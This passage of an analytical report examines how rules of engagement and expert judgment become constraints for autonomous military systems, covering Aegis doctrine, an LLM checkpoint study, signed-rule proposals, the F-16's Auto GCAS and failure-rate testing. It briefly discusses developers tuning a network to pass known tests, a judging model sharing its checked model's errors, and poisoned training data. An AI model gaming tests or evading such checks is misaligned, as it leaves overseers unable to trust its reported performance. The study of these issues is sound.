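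*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty: the sailor overboard, a drifting lifeboat, pirates attacking a merchant ship, and a hospital ship that an enemy has rigged to give off a warship's electronic signals. If a robot swarm reacts immediately in the last scenario, it attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which is a war crime. The constrained orders prevent this automatic attack by requiring a person to confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force.

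They use these scenarios to derive four levels of qualification for unmanned vehicles. The lowest covers rescue work close to the commander, and the highest covers lethal force against an enemy who uses deception. They recommend that the Navy qualify vehicles for its missions much as it qualifies sailors. This process could supply evidence for the "canIdentify" entries, which are otherwise only assertions.

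The evidence so far is limited. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project summary, reports that the group has demonstrated its concepts in tests and simulation and is working towards field experiments. The group's earlier sea trials used research submarines, not weapons.

### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's air-defence cruisers and destroyers. The Navy describes its core as a computer-based command and decision element. The first Aegis ship, the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, entered service in 1983. NAVSEA, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says the system takes seconds to go from detecting a threat to engaging it. A fast missile flying just above the waves may leave a crew less than a minute between detection and impact.

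Crews therefore make some of their decisions in advance. They enter doctrine statements, if-then rules that determine how the system reacts to a radar track with certain properties. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification that covers manuals for ship combat systems in general, calls this the "manual insertion" of doctrine to adjust automated reactions to threats. The statements that ships actually use are not public, but one might look like this, with invented numbers:

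IF the track is within 30 kilometres, closing on the ship, faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 100 metres, and has not identified itself as friendly,
THEN engage.

Each condition excludes something. Speed alone can't distinguish anti-ship missiles from airliners, because some of the missiles are no faster, but airliners don't cruise at 100 metres. A friendly jet flying low over the sea with a broken transponder would still match every condition.

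Such doctrine has to take into account more than rules of engagement. Specifications for a related American system, which defends ships with short-range missiles, also listed the ship's readiness, the environment and the weapons on board. The software had to use all of these to choose a weapon and the number of missiles to fire. Crews of Aegis ships also decide how much a doctrine statement may do on its own. It can leave the decision to fire with an operator, or it can start an engagement without a further order while operators watch and can still stop it.

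Aegis shows that a crew can write firing rules in advance and take them to sea, but the task is easier there because very few civilian objects behave like a missile. On a farm road, most of the people a drone encounters are civilians, and many of them carry tools that could be mistaken for weapons. Aegis's long service is also weak evidence of how often its doctrine statements match the wrong track, because ships seldom fire in earnest and the details are usually secret. The *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis cruiser, but people gave the order to fire, so that disaster is not evidence for or against doctrine statements.

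### Rules in plain English for a language model

All the designs so far need a person to turn each written rule into a logical condition, but a language model can work from the written rule itself. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

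They wrote ten numbered rules of engagement. ROE-01 forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, ROE-05 prevents operators from overriding the rules, and ROE-10 requires defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. Another twenty rules cover procedures and what each machine can do, including one that requires at least one machine at every gate.

When a command arrives, a retrieval program compares its wording with all thirty rules and picks the three closest. The language model receives these three rules, the command and the current state of the machines, and returns a plan in the form of a list of actions. A judging model then checks the plan against the rules and, after the machines have acted, checks whether they did what the plan required.

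The retrieval step is a weak point. One of its two measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" and "A drone must continuously monitor the north gate checkpoint" share six of eleven distinct words, for a score of 0.55. But "Open fire on the pickup" shares no words with ROE-01 and scores zero, although no rule is more relevant to that command. The other measure, which looks for similar strings of letters, is unlikely to help much. Thirty short rules would fit into a single prompt, so the designers could include them all to avoid missing a relevant one, though answers would be somewhat slower.

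Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small open models and scored each mission in two ways. The hybrid score was the judging model's overall verdict, while the strict score required the machines to carry out every action and obey every rule. Gemma-2B passed all ten missions on both scores and took an average of 4.17 seconds per command. LLaMA-3.1-8B passed eight on the hybrid score and seven on the strict one. The hybrid results for each type of scenario imply nine passes for Mistral-7B and two for Qwen-2.5-7B. But Solanki and colleagues also report that the system recognised 78 per cent of Qwen's successful missions (a recall of 0.78), which is impossible if there were only two.

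Gemma passed all ten commands, but even if they were a fair sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. None of the commands called for lethal force. The only one designed to break a rule, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", conflicted with the requirement to cover every gate, which is a procedural rule and not one of the ten rules of engagement. The study therefore hardly tested ROE-01, the rule that would matter most for an armed drone.

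The judging model is also the same language model as the one it checks, with different instructions, so both may make the same errors of interpretation. Because the hybrid score is the judge's verdict, lenient judging raises the score. One of LLaMA's eight passes failed the strict test.

Speed could also be a problem, because Gemma would use more than four of the six seconds that the drone had to decide about the approaching pickup. The study used an ordinary desktop processor, so better hardware would help. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The leading models of 2026 would probably follow the rules more reliably, but a small drone may have neither the power to run them nor a radio link to a computer that can.

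### A proposal for signed rules

After a wrongful attack, investigators need to know who approved which version of each rule. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) partly for this purpose. They list its empirical validation as an open question and leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

Under the proposal, a planner drafts a mission plan in the usual format and adds programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with an exact rule, which specifies a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer approves the plan by signing it cryptographically. Before the machine acts, a component called a legal interlock checks the clauses and allows the act, denies it, or refers it to a named officer. For certain kinds of attack, the plan can require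 several officers' interlocks to allow the act.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries four clauses on a dedicated chip, which tests every manoeuvre against them even when the drone has lost its radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of each decision, and a system on the ground checks the record against two more clauses.

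Pairing each paragraph with a clause would give engineers much of the traceability they need. But a signature only shows who approved a clause, and the clause may still differ in meaning from the paragraph. For example, the faulty formula that allowed a launch at a pickup after its driver had braked could carry a valid signature.

Withdrawing permission also works only when the drone can receive the message. A drone that is out of contact keeps its authority until it reaches the limits of time, area or target type in its plan. So AULA would not prevent the launch described earlier, at the pickup with children in the back, unless the plan also made each authorisation expire within seconds.

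### The designs compared

| Design | Source of the rules | Who writes them | Can they change in the field? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Law of armed conflict and rules of engagement | Developers, from rules that military authors supply | Between missions; two people can override a prohibition | Simulated scenarios, and one experimenter playing a user |
| Naval Postgraduate School ontology | Mission orders, rules of engagement and the commander's guidance | Mission planners, with a commander's approval | New orders need a new check | Logical checks and simulation |
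| Aegis doctrine statements | Tactical doctrine, with rules of engagement as one input | The ship's crew | Yes, the crew can enter new ones | In service since 1983, but with few public details |
| Checkpoint language model | Thirty rules in plain English | The researchers | Someone could edit the text, but the study did not test this | Ten commands to each of four models, in simulation |
| AULA (proposal) | Rules of engagement, targeting directives and the mission plan | A planner, with a legal officer's review and an approving officer's signature | By signed amendment, if the radio link works | A fictional example |

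### One convoy rule in two designs

Suppose the battalion commander adds a rule for the convoy escort: the drone shall not launch at a target within 200 metres of a house without the battalion commander's approval. In the ethical governor, this becomes an entry in the list of constraints:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Rules of engagement |
| Explanation | No launch near houses without the battalion commander's approval |
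| Status | Active |
| Condition | Target within 200 m of a house and no approval from the battalion commander |

The entry can only block a launch. To permit one, the governor also needs an obligation, such as "vehicles that attack the convoy must be engaged". If the governor blocks the launch, it reports the reason to the operator and the drone's planning software. The entry doesn't specify what the drone should do instead.

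In the Naval Postgraduate School's design, the planners have to specify that in the orders:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If the drone is about to break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the attacking pickup | Go to 4 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2. Ask the battalion commander for approval | Go to 1 | Go to 3 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Warn the convoy and keep the pickup in view | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
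| 4. Resume the escort | End of mission | Return to base | Return to base |

Goals 1 and 2 form a loop, which the group allows only with a time limit, because otherwise the drone might wait forever for an answer. If the pickup leaves six seconds for a launch, the limit can be only two or three seconds. Most battalion commanders could not assess the situation that quickly, so the drone would usually end up at goal 3. Planners who work through the table will notice this before the mission, but the governor's entry gives them no reason to think about it.

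The reasoner can confirm that every outcome has a next step and that someone has declared the drone able to detect when it is about to break the rule. In both designs, though, the drone would probably measure the distance to houses on a stored map, so neither would protect a family whose house was built after the last survey.

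## Drawing constraints from pilots, operators and other experts

The designs that turn rules of engagement into code all start from written text, but much of what keeps an aircraft or a weapon safe is not written in any order or regulation, because everyone trained for the job already knows it. A fighter pilot does not need a manual to know not to pull up sharply while a tanker's fuel boom is attached to the aircraft, but the requirements for the F-16's automatic ground-collision system have to state that it shall not start a recovery during aerial refuelling.

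Drawing this knowledge out of experts is called elicitation. Asking them directly for rules seldom reveals much, because experienced people do much of their work without putting it into words. Convoy soldiers asked what an armed drone should never do, for example, will probably say that it should never hit the trucks, which the analyst already knew. Analysts therefore ask experts to recall, imagine, judge or perform particular cases.

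### Four ways to find a constraint

An interview can start from an incident that the expert remembers. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who studied fire commanders in the 1980s, developed the critical decision method for such interviews. The interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's judgment made a difference and listens to the whole story. The interviewer and the expert then put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what other options there were and what a beginner would have missed.

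Suppose a sergeant who has guarded supply convoys tells an interviewer about a man who ran at the trucks waving something dark. The sergeant held fire because the man kept pointing at the road ahead, and he turned out to be warning them about a bomb. The interview produces a cue that no regulation mentions, pointing at the road, and a tentative constraint that the drone shall not treat running towards the convoy as sufficient evidence of an attack. However, both come from one person's memory of one day, and knowing the outcome may have changed what the sergeant remembers.

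Scenario walkthroughs can cover events that have never happened. The analyst describes a situation step by step, asks what the expert would do, and then changes one detail at a time. The analyst might start with a pickup driving towards the parked trucks, then add a trailer full of hay, then a failed radio. If a change alters the expert's answer, the analyst has found a limit or an exception to the rule. Lawyers and ethicists can supply exceptions in the same way. However, people may choose differently in a walkthrough than they would in a real encounter.

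Ratings of recorded behaviour are better for finding numbers. Ten drone operators might watch clips of a drone passing a truck at different distances and mark each pass as acceptable or not. If two accept 20 metres, five accept 30 and nine accept 40, the analyst has turned "not too close" into a range. But the ratings don't determine where in that range to set the limit. A 40-metre limit would satisfy nearly everyone but give the cameras a poorer view, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

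The fourth method is to have experts perform the task while instruments record them. An analyst or a program then searches these demonstrations for a rule that would explain what the experts did and avoided. Demonstrations can capture habits that experts would never mention in an interview, but not the reasons for those habits.

### Auto GCAS: ranked priorities

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of expert judgment becoming a tested constraint. It is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on something else. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

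*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

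*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives the designers' three priorities, in order, as "do no harm", "do not impede" and avoiding collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list twenty of the resulting requirements in generalised form, and only three concern preventing collisions. Most of the rest specify when the system must not interfere. It must not act during landings or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it or switch it off.

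Because of this order, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, even if the aircraft is about to crash. A faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers accepted losing some aircraft the system might have saved so that it would not cause a crash itself.

"Do not impede" also ranks above preventing collisions, because a system that pilots switch off can't protect them. Earlier systems only gave warnings, and so many were false that pilots learned to ignore them or turned them off, as Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*. A system that takes over the controls could annoy pilots even more. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably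 make pilots switch Auto GCAS off.

### How late is late enough?

To avoid being a nuisance, the system had to wait until after an alert pilot would have pulled up. No regulation specified when that was, so researchers measured it in 1995. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The anxiety ratings helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

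The researchers expressed the results as "time available", the number of seconds left before even the hardest recovery would hit the ground. At zero, the aircraft would just scrape it. They settled on a criterion of 1.5 seconds:

□ (automatic recovery starts → time available < 1.5 s)

The system therefore has to act in the last second and a half before the aircraft can no longer turn in time to recover. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget, and the pilots' judgment determines when it starts.

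Measuring the margin in seconds was new, since earlier efforts had used height above the ground. An aircraft flying at 230 metres per second loses about 200 metres of height each second in a 60-degree dive and about 40 in a 10-degree dive. If it starts its hardest recovery 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, it clears flat ground by about 300 metres in the steep dive and about 60 in the shallow one. A fixed 300-metre margin would annoy a pilot who was flying low on purpose, while a fixed 60-metre margin would leave the steep dive only 0.3 seconds to spare.

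The pilots' knowledge also influenced the recovery manoeuvre. The F-16 always rolls to wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, because pilots train to do this themselves. Pilots can also choose between two protection levels. The "norm" setting has safety buffers suited to most flying, and "min" shrinks them for low-level flight, which reduces protection.

The 1.5-second criterion is based on measurements of pilots who had no automatic protection, and the design relies on pilots flying the same way after they get it. Better measurement would not remove this limitation. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much could fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as an automatic recovery approaches. They help pilots anticipate the recovery, but could also help them fly closer to the ground.

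### What tests and rescues show about the trigger

Flight testing by the Air Force Research Laboratory ended in the autumn of 2010. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were a fair sample of later ones, the failure rate would be below about one in 550, with 95 per cent confidence. However, they were deliberate tests, and real emergencies may be messier.

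The US government credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch, Tal Galaor, gave the same totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force is still expanding and upgrading its own version, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

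The rescues are strong evidence that the system works but weak evidence for the 1.5-second figure, because a trigger at 1.3 or 1.8 seconds might have saved the same people. The criterion matters more for whether pilots leave the system on. The best evidence on that comes from Lyons and colleagues, who surveyed and then interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The biggest reason these pilots trusted Auto GCAS was its ability to avoid false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, the arrows and the familiar manoeuvre. These test pilots were unusual users, though, because they had seen the system work many times.

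Lyons and colleagues found that the timing criterion can stay the same for all aircraft, because the hardest recovery already takes each one's abilities into account. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue that researchers have given nuisance too little attention. Their design adjusts barrier functions, the stricter versions of constraints that safety filters enforce, to the aircraft's flight conditions so that the system does not intervene too early.

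### One behaviour, several rules

The 1995 researchers knew in advance that they were looking for the moment when a pilot pulls up. Inferring a constraint from demonstrations is harder when nobody knows what the expert was avoiding, or why.

A program can approach this by assuming that experts choose the best option their constraints allow. In 2020, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, published a method that begins with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose a drone can take three equally good routes from the last truck to the first, and an operator takes the left-hand one ten times out of ten. If all the permitted routes are equally likely, then

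probability of the recordings = (1 / number of permitted routes)¹⁰

If an operator picks at random among three routes, the probability of going left ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. A rule against one of the other routes raises it to about 1 in 1,000, and a rule against both raises it to 1. Choosing the rules that make the operator's behaviour most probable therefore tends to forbid everything the operator didn't do, even if the operator went left out of habit. To limit this, researchers consider only certain kinds of rule and stop adding them when another would raise the probability only slightly.

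Even a short list of plausible rules can leave the matter open. Suppose ten operators control the convoy drone in a simulator. In every run the trucks have stopped, a pickup is driving towards them, and the last turning off the road is 300 metres from the trucks. No operator launches a missile until the pickup has passed the turning. Two rules fit all ten runs:

Rule A: □ (launch at x → dist(x, trucks) ≤ 300)

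Rule B: □ (launch at x → x has passed the last turning)

Rule A is about distance. Rule B is about what the driver might be doing, because a driver who can still turn off may be going somewhere else. On the simulated road the two rules always agree, but on other roads they don't:

- If the last turning is 600 metres from the trucks, Rule A makes the drone wait while a pickup travelling at 20 metres per second covers another 300 metres. That costs the soldiers 15 seconds.
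- If the turning is 150 metres away, Rule A allows a launch at a farmer who is about to turn off for home. Rule B forbids it. But in the earlier example the drone had to launch by 180 metres to keep a car bomb away from the soldiers, so under Rule B it would always be too late.

The analyst can run the simulator again with the turning at 600 metres. If an operator launches at a pickup 450 metres away, Rule A is wrong, unless the operator made a mistake. If every operator waits until 300 metres, Rule A becomes more likely, but Rule B is still possible because it only forbids early launches and never requires one. Demonstrations can only refute a prohibition, since an expert may have many reasons for not doing something, so the analyst still has to ask the operators why they waited.

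The F-16 researchers avoided a similar ambiguity by varying the dives in their experiment. If every pilot had dived at the same angle and speed, a rule about height and a rule about time would have fitted the recoveries equally well.

### When experts disagree or are too sure

Analysts should ask experts for their reasons before combining their estimates. Suppose the commander wants to know how long drivers need to react to a warning flare, and five experienced soldiers answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 seconds. The average is 5 seconds, which none of them gave. The median is 3, but it would be the same if the highest answer were 4, and the soldier who said 13 may be the only one who has met tractor drivers wearing ear protection and looking back at their ploughs. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects estimates and reasons in rounds. Experts answer separately,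 read an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a corporal to disagree with a colonel, but the group can still converge on a wrong answer.

Some disagreements between experts can't sensibly be averaged. If half the pilots would pass a radio mast on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the mast. An analyst who finds such a split should write a rule that allows both routes, or ask whether the two groups had different situations in mind.

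Overconfidence is hard to notice because confident experts often sound the most convincing. Psychologists test for it by asking people for ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right answer. Many studies have found that the ranges contain it much less often than that. The mathematician Roger Cooke turned this test into a way of weighting experts, which analysts have used to assess risks from nuclear plants and volcanoes. They mix seed questions, whose answers they already know, with the questions they need answered, and give more weight to experts whose ranges on the seed questions are both accurate and narrow.

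For the convoy, the seed questions might concern the stopping distances of pickups on gravel, which testers have measured. Suppose one soldier's 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer for nine questions out of ten, and another's for only four. A well-calibrated person would do as badly as the second soldier about once in 7,000 attempts. The analyst then asks both for the chance that a driver needs more than four seconds to react to a flare. The first says 10 per cent and the second says 40. The combined estimate is

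P = w₁ × 10% + w₂ × 40%

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Equal weights give 25 per cent, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 16 per cent. Comparisons mostly favour weighting by performance, although the advantage is smaller on questions that the analysts did not use to set the weights.

An analyst can use seed questions to decide which experts to prefer only when the question at issue has a right answer. There is no right answer to how much risk to a farmer is acceptable to protect a truck, so the analyst can only report how the experts are divided and leave that choice to the commander.

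How the experts learned also matters. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right. Pilots recovering from dives meet both conditions, because the ground doesn't move and every recovery shows them how much room they had. Soldiers judging hostile intent often don't meet both. Whether they fire at a pickup or hold fire and it turns away, they may never learn if the driver was an attacker. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore a poor guide to how well a constraint on hostile intent would work.

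An analyst can test such a constraint on people who didn't help write it. A second group of operators could watch new recordings, including some where the constraint gives a surprising result, and mark where they disagree with it. Agreement would show that the constraint matches what trained people think, but not that they are right about the drivers.

### Teaching expert rules to a learning agent

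Once experts and analysts have agreed on a constraint, developers can use it to train a machine. Reinforcement learning normally requires an agent to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) try to reduce this need by writing safety knowledge in first-order logic, which can make statements about every object of a given kind. A parking rule, for example, is that the car must keep a certain minimum distance from every object.

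At each step, the agent chooses an action and a neural network predicts what state will follow. The program checks the rule against the prediction, gives the agent a reward of 1 if the predicted state satisfies it and 0 if not, and adds this to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + rule reward

Earlier researchers guided agents with rules that recommend actions. In KoGuN, a system from 2020, an expert supplies rules such as "if the situation is like this, then do that", and a second module refines them. Barez and colleagues object that such rules come close to programming the actions directly, and that they work only if the agent can observe everything the rules mention. Their own rules describe acceptable states and let the agent work out how to stay in them. One example requires the agent either to keep a minimum distance from an object or to slow down near it.

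Barez and colleagues tested System III on games and control tasks, not weapons. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the rule limits the cart's position and the pole's angle. They report that even this simple rule made learning faster and safer. In Safety Gym, three kinds of simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, some of which move. The researchers left out the task reward here, so the formula had to cover both reaching the goal and avoiding the hazards.

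The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms that pursue reward alone, and a "Lagrangian" version of each that adjusts a penalty for breaking constraints as training goes on. The table averages the six Safety Gym results for each method, from three robots with fixed hazards and with a mixture of fixed and moving ones:

| Method | Task score (highest = 1) | Constraint satisfaction |
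|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 17% |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 42% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.53 | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 84% |
| System III | 0.75 | 95% |

System III broke its constraints least often and scored higher on the task than either Lagrangian method. The published summary gives PPO-Lagrangian a task score of 0.15 and 83 per cent constraint satisfaction. These can't be the averages of its six results, but System III leads on either set of figures. Each result comes from only three training runs with different random starting points.

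These experiments provide little evidence about elicitation, because the researchers apparently wrote the rules themselves and interviewed nobody. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that generating expert constraints remains difficult and understudied. Their formulas show how easily a rule can change when it is translated into symbols. In one example, a robot crosses a slippery 20-by-20 grid with some unsafe squares. One version of the rule requires the robot to stay at least a set distance from the unsafe squares, but another reverses the inequality and requires it to stay within that distance. The reversal is presumably a misprint, but an agent trained on it would be rewarded for staying near the unsafe squares.

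The slippery grid also shows a limit of checking predictions. The robot moves as intended 85 per cent of the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring square, but its model initially predicts that every move will succeed. Until the model improves, the robot can choose a step that the model predicts will satisfy the rule and still slide into an unsafe square.

The rule reward is also only a soft constraint. Even after training, the agents in Safety Gym violated their constraints about 5 per cent of the time. A convoy drone that kept its distance from the trucks only 95 per cent of the time would still need a runtime filter to stop it from hitting one.

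## Deriving limits from test results

Researchers derived the 1.5-second criterion for the F-16's automatic recovery by measuring pilots. Testers can also measure the machine and turn the results into limits that aren't in any policy and that experts could not have guessed. They can look for conditions in which the machine performs worse, fit formulas to recorded runs, or copy the behaviour of an older system that people already trust.

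### Finding where performance falls off

Suppose testers want to know how far away the convoy drone can reliably tell that a person is unarmed. On a clear day they film 1,000 unarmed people at each of five distances and count how many the vision network labels as armed. The numbers are invented:

| Distance | Unarmed people labelled as armed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 3 |
| 400 m | 4 |
| 600 m | 6 |
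| 700 m | 21 |
| 800 m | 90 |

If the commander accepts an error rate of up to 1 per cent, these results suggest a limit of 600 metres:

□ (launch at a person → distance to that person ≤ 600 m)

The limit becomes part of the drone's operating envelope. It depends on the test data and on the commander's choice of 1 per cent as the highest acceptable error rate. If the commander had accepted 3 per cent, the same data would have given a limit of 700 metres.

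The drone also needs a limit that depends on light, because at dusk the error rate might exceed 1 per cent at 350 metres. Its camera can measure light, but it has no instrument that detects whether local farmers use tools the network has never seen. A limit that depends on something the drone cannot detect can only bind the commander, who decides whether to launch it.

Ten values each for distance, light, height, dust and target speed make 100,000 combinations, far too many to fly. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers of autonomous systems to start with large batches of cheap experiments on single components. They can then save live tests for the conditions where they would learn most, since a test that the AI is sure to pass or fail adds little information. Boundary-search programs help by concentrating on conditions where a model's output changes quickly, which for the drone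 would be between 600 and 800 metres. These programs find the boundary in the simulation, but the real one may be elsewhere. When live results differ from the simulated ones, the team has to find the faulty assumption, correct the model and run the batch again.

Testers also need to test past the limit to learn whether the drone performs slightly worse or much worse at 610 metres. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, calls for tests that stress a system at least to the limits of its planned missions, and some systems beyond their normal operating limits.

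Officials can widen an envelope as evidence comes in. Under what the Department of Defense calls task-based certification, they approve a system for one task at a time. They might allow the drone to follow vehicles by day long before they allow it to fire at people.

### What 300 clean runs show

Testers often have no failures to plot, only a series of successes. Suppose every run has the same chance p of failing, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set that chance to 5 per cent:

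(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is p = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such test series would finish without a failure. The probability that the true rate is below 1 per cent need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

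For small failure rates, the equation reduces to a rule of thumb, p ≈ 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million runs without a failure. At ten minutes per run, one drone could finish 300 runs in 50 hours, but three million would take 57 years of continuous testing.

A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, testers would need about 475 runs in total with no second failure. The same reasoning undermines the 600-metre limit. Six errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 per cent, which is more than the commander accepted. The four errors at 400 metres are compatible with a rate of up to 0.9 per cent, so a cautious tester would set the limit there or film more people at 600 metres.

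Runs from before a repair tested a different drone, so strictly the testers should restart the count from zero after each repair. The Department of Defense suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, then using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. It also warns that most models of this kind leave out changes in the environment.

### Why the calculation breaks down in war

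The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers make 300 runs by replaying 30 recordings ten times each with small changes, they may have little more evidence than 30 runs would give. The bound for 30 runs is about 10 per cent.

It also assumes that the runs resemble the conditions the drone will meet. Suppose the testers fly 290 runs in daylight and 10 at dusk, and the drone never fails in daylight but fails one time in five at dusk. There is still about an 11 per cent chance that all 300 runs will succeed. The 1 per cent bound would be correct for that mixture, whose overall failure rate is 0.67 per cent. But an enemy who has noticed the weakness will attack only at dusk, when the drone fails one time in five. A larger test with the same mixture would uncover some of the dusk failures, but its average failure rate would still apply only if attackers chose their hour at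 random.

Conditions can also change without enemy action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI can get rapidly worse outside its training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. The paper also warns that testing in too narrow a range of conditions can make a weapon worse. For example, if developers train a weapon on many climates but keep adjusting it until it passes tests held only in temperate Europe, they may fit it to Europe and make it worse in tropical terrain, even though it trained on such terrain.

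Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in the field is necessarily lower than test estimates, because finite data cannot cover an open world. "Necessarily" is too strong, since a quiet road may be easier than a demanding test range. Their more useful questions are how much performance will drop, whether an adversary can cause the drop, and how anyone would know the data had gone out of date.

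One partial remedy is to report a separate failure rate for each condition and plan for the highest, though the enemy may still find a condition that was not tested. Bounding the rate at 1 per cent in each of twenty conditions takes 6,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation.

### What US programmes have to measure

CSIAC (2025), an information centre that the Pentagon sponsors, describes a division of labour in US test guidance: instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how. In its 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense asks for measurements that the convoy drone's testers could translate like this:

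| What to measure | For the convoy drone |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all its labels that are right |
| Precision | The share of people labelled as armed who are armed |
| Recall | The share of armed people whom it labels as armed |
| Unintended tasks | How often it does something nobody asked for |
| Response time | How quickly it reacts to an order to stop |
| The user's ability to predict it | Whether the commander notices when it leaves its envelope |
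| Diversity and realism of the test data | How far the test images differ from the training images, and how closely they match the road |
| Drift | Whether results get worse as seasons, tactics or software change |

The manual does not set pass marks. Each programme sets its own performance requirements, so a test report can contain all of these measurements without showing whether the drone is good enough.

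The manual's most valuable requirement is that test organisations keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar cases and stays hidden from the developers. Without it, developers could adjust the network until it passed known tests, and the failure-rate calculation would mean very little. The manual also covers attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive it. But it excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, so it does not cover the drone's steering network.

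The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on a system as much as its performance justifies, and emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. For instance, a network's accuracy could rise because it recognises parked cars better, even if it still confuses shovels with rifles. CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising the measures with testers and operators.

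Independent data may become scarcer. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual, to shrink to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff. The office also reviews requests from programmes it oversees for exceptions to the manual. In January 2026 he also announced a group that can waive requirements not set by statute when they slow the adoption of AI. Operational tests of major weapons are required by law, but much of the manual's detail is not. More of the numbers behind a limit will probably come from the companies that built the system.

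### Mining formulas from recorded runs

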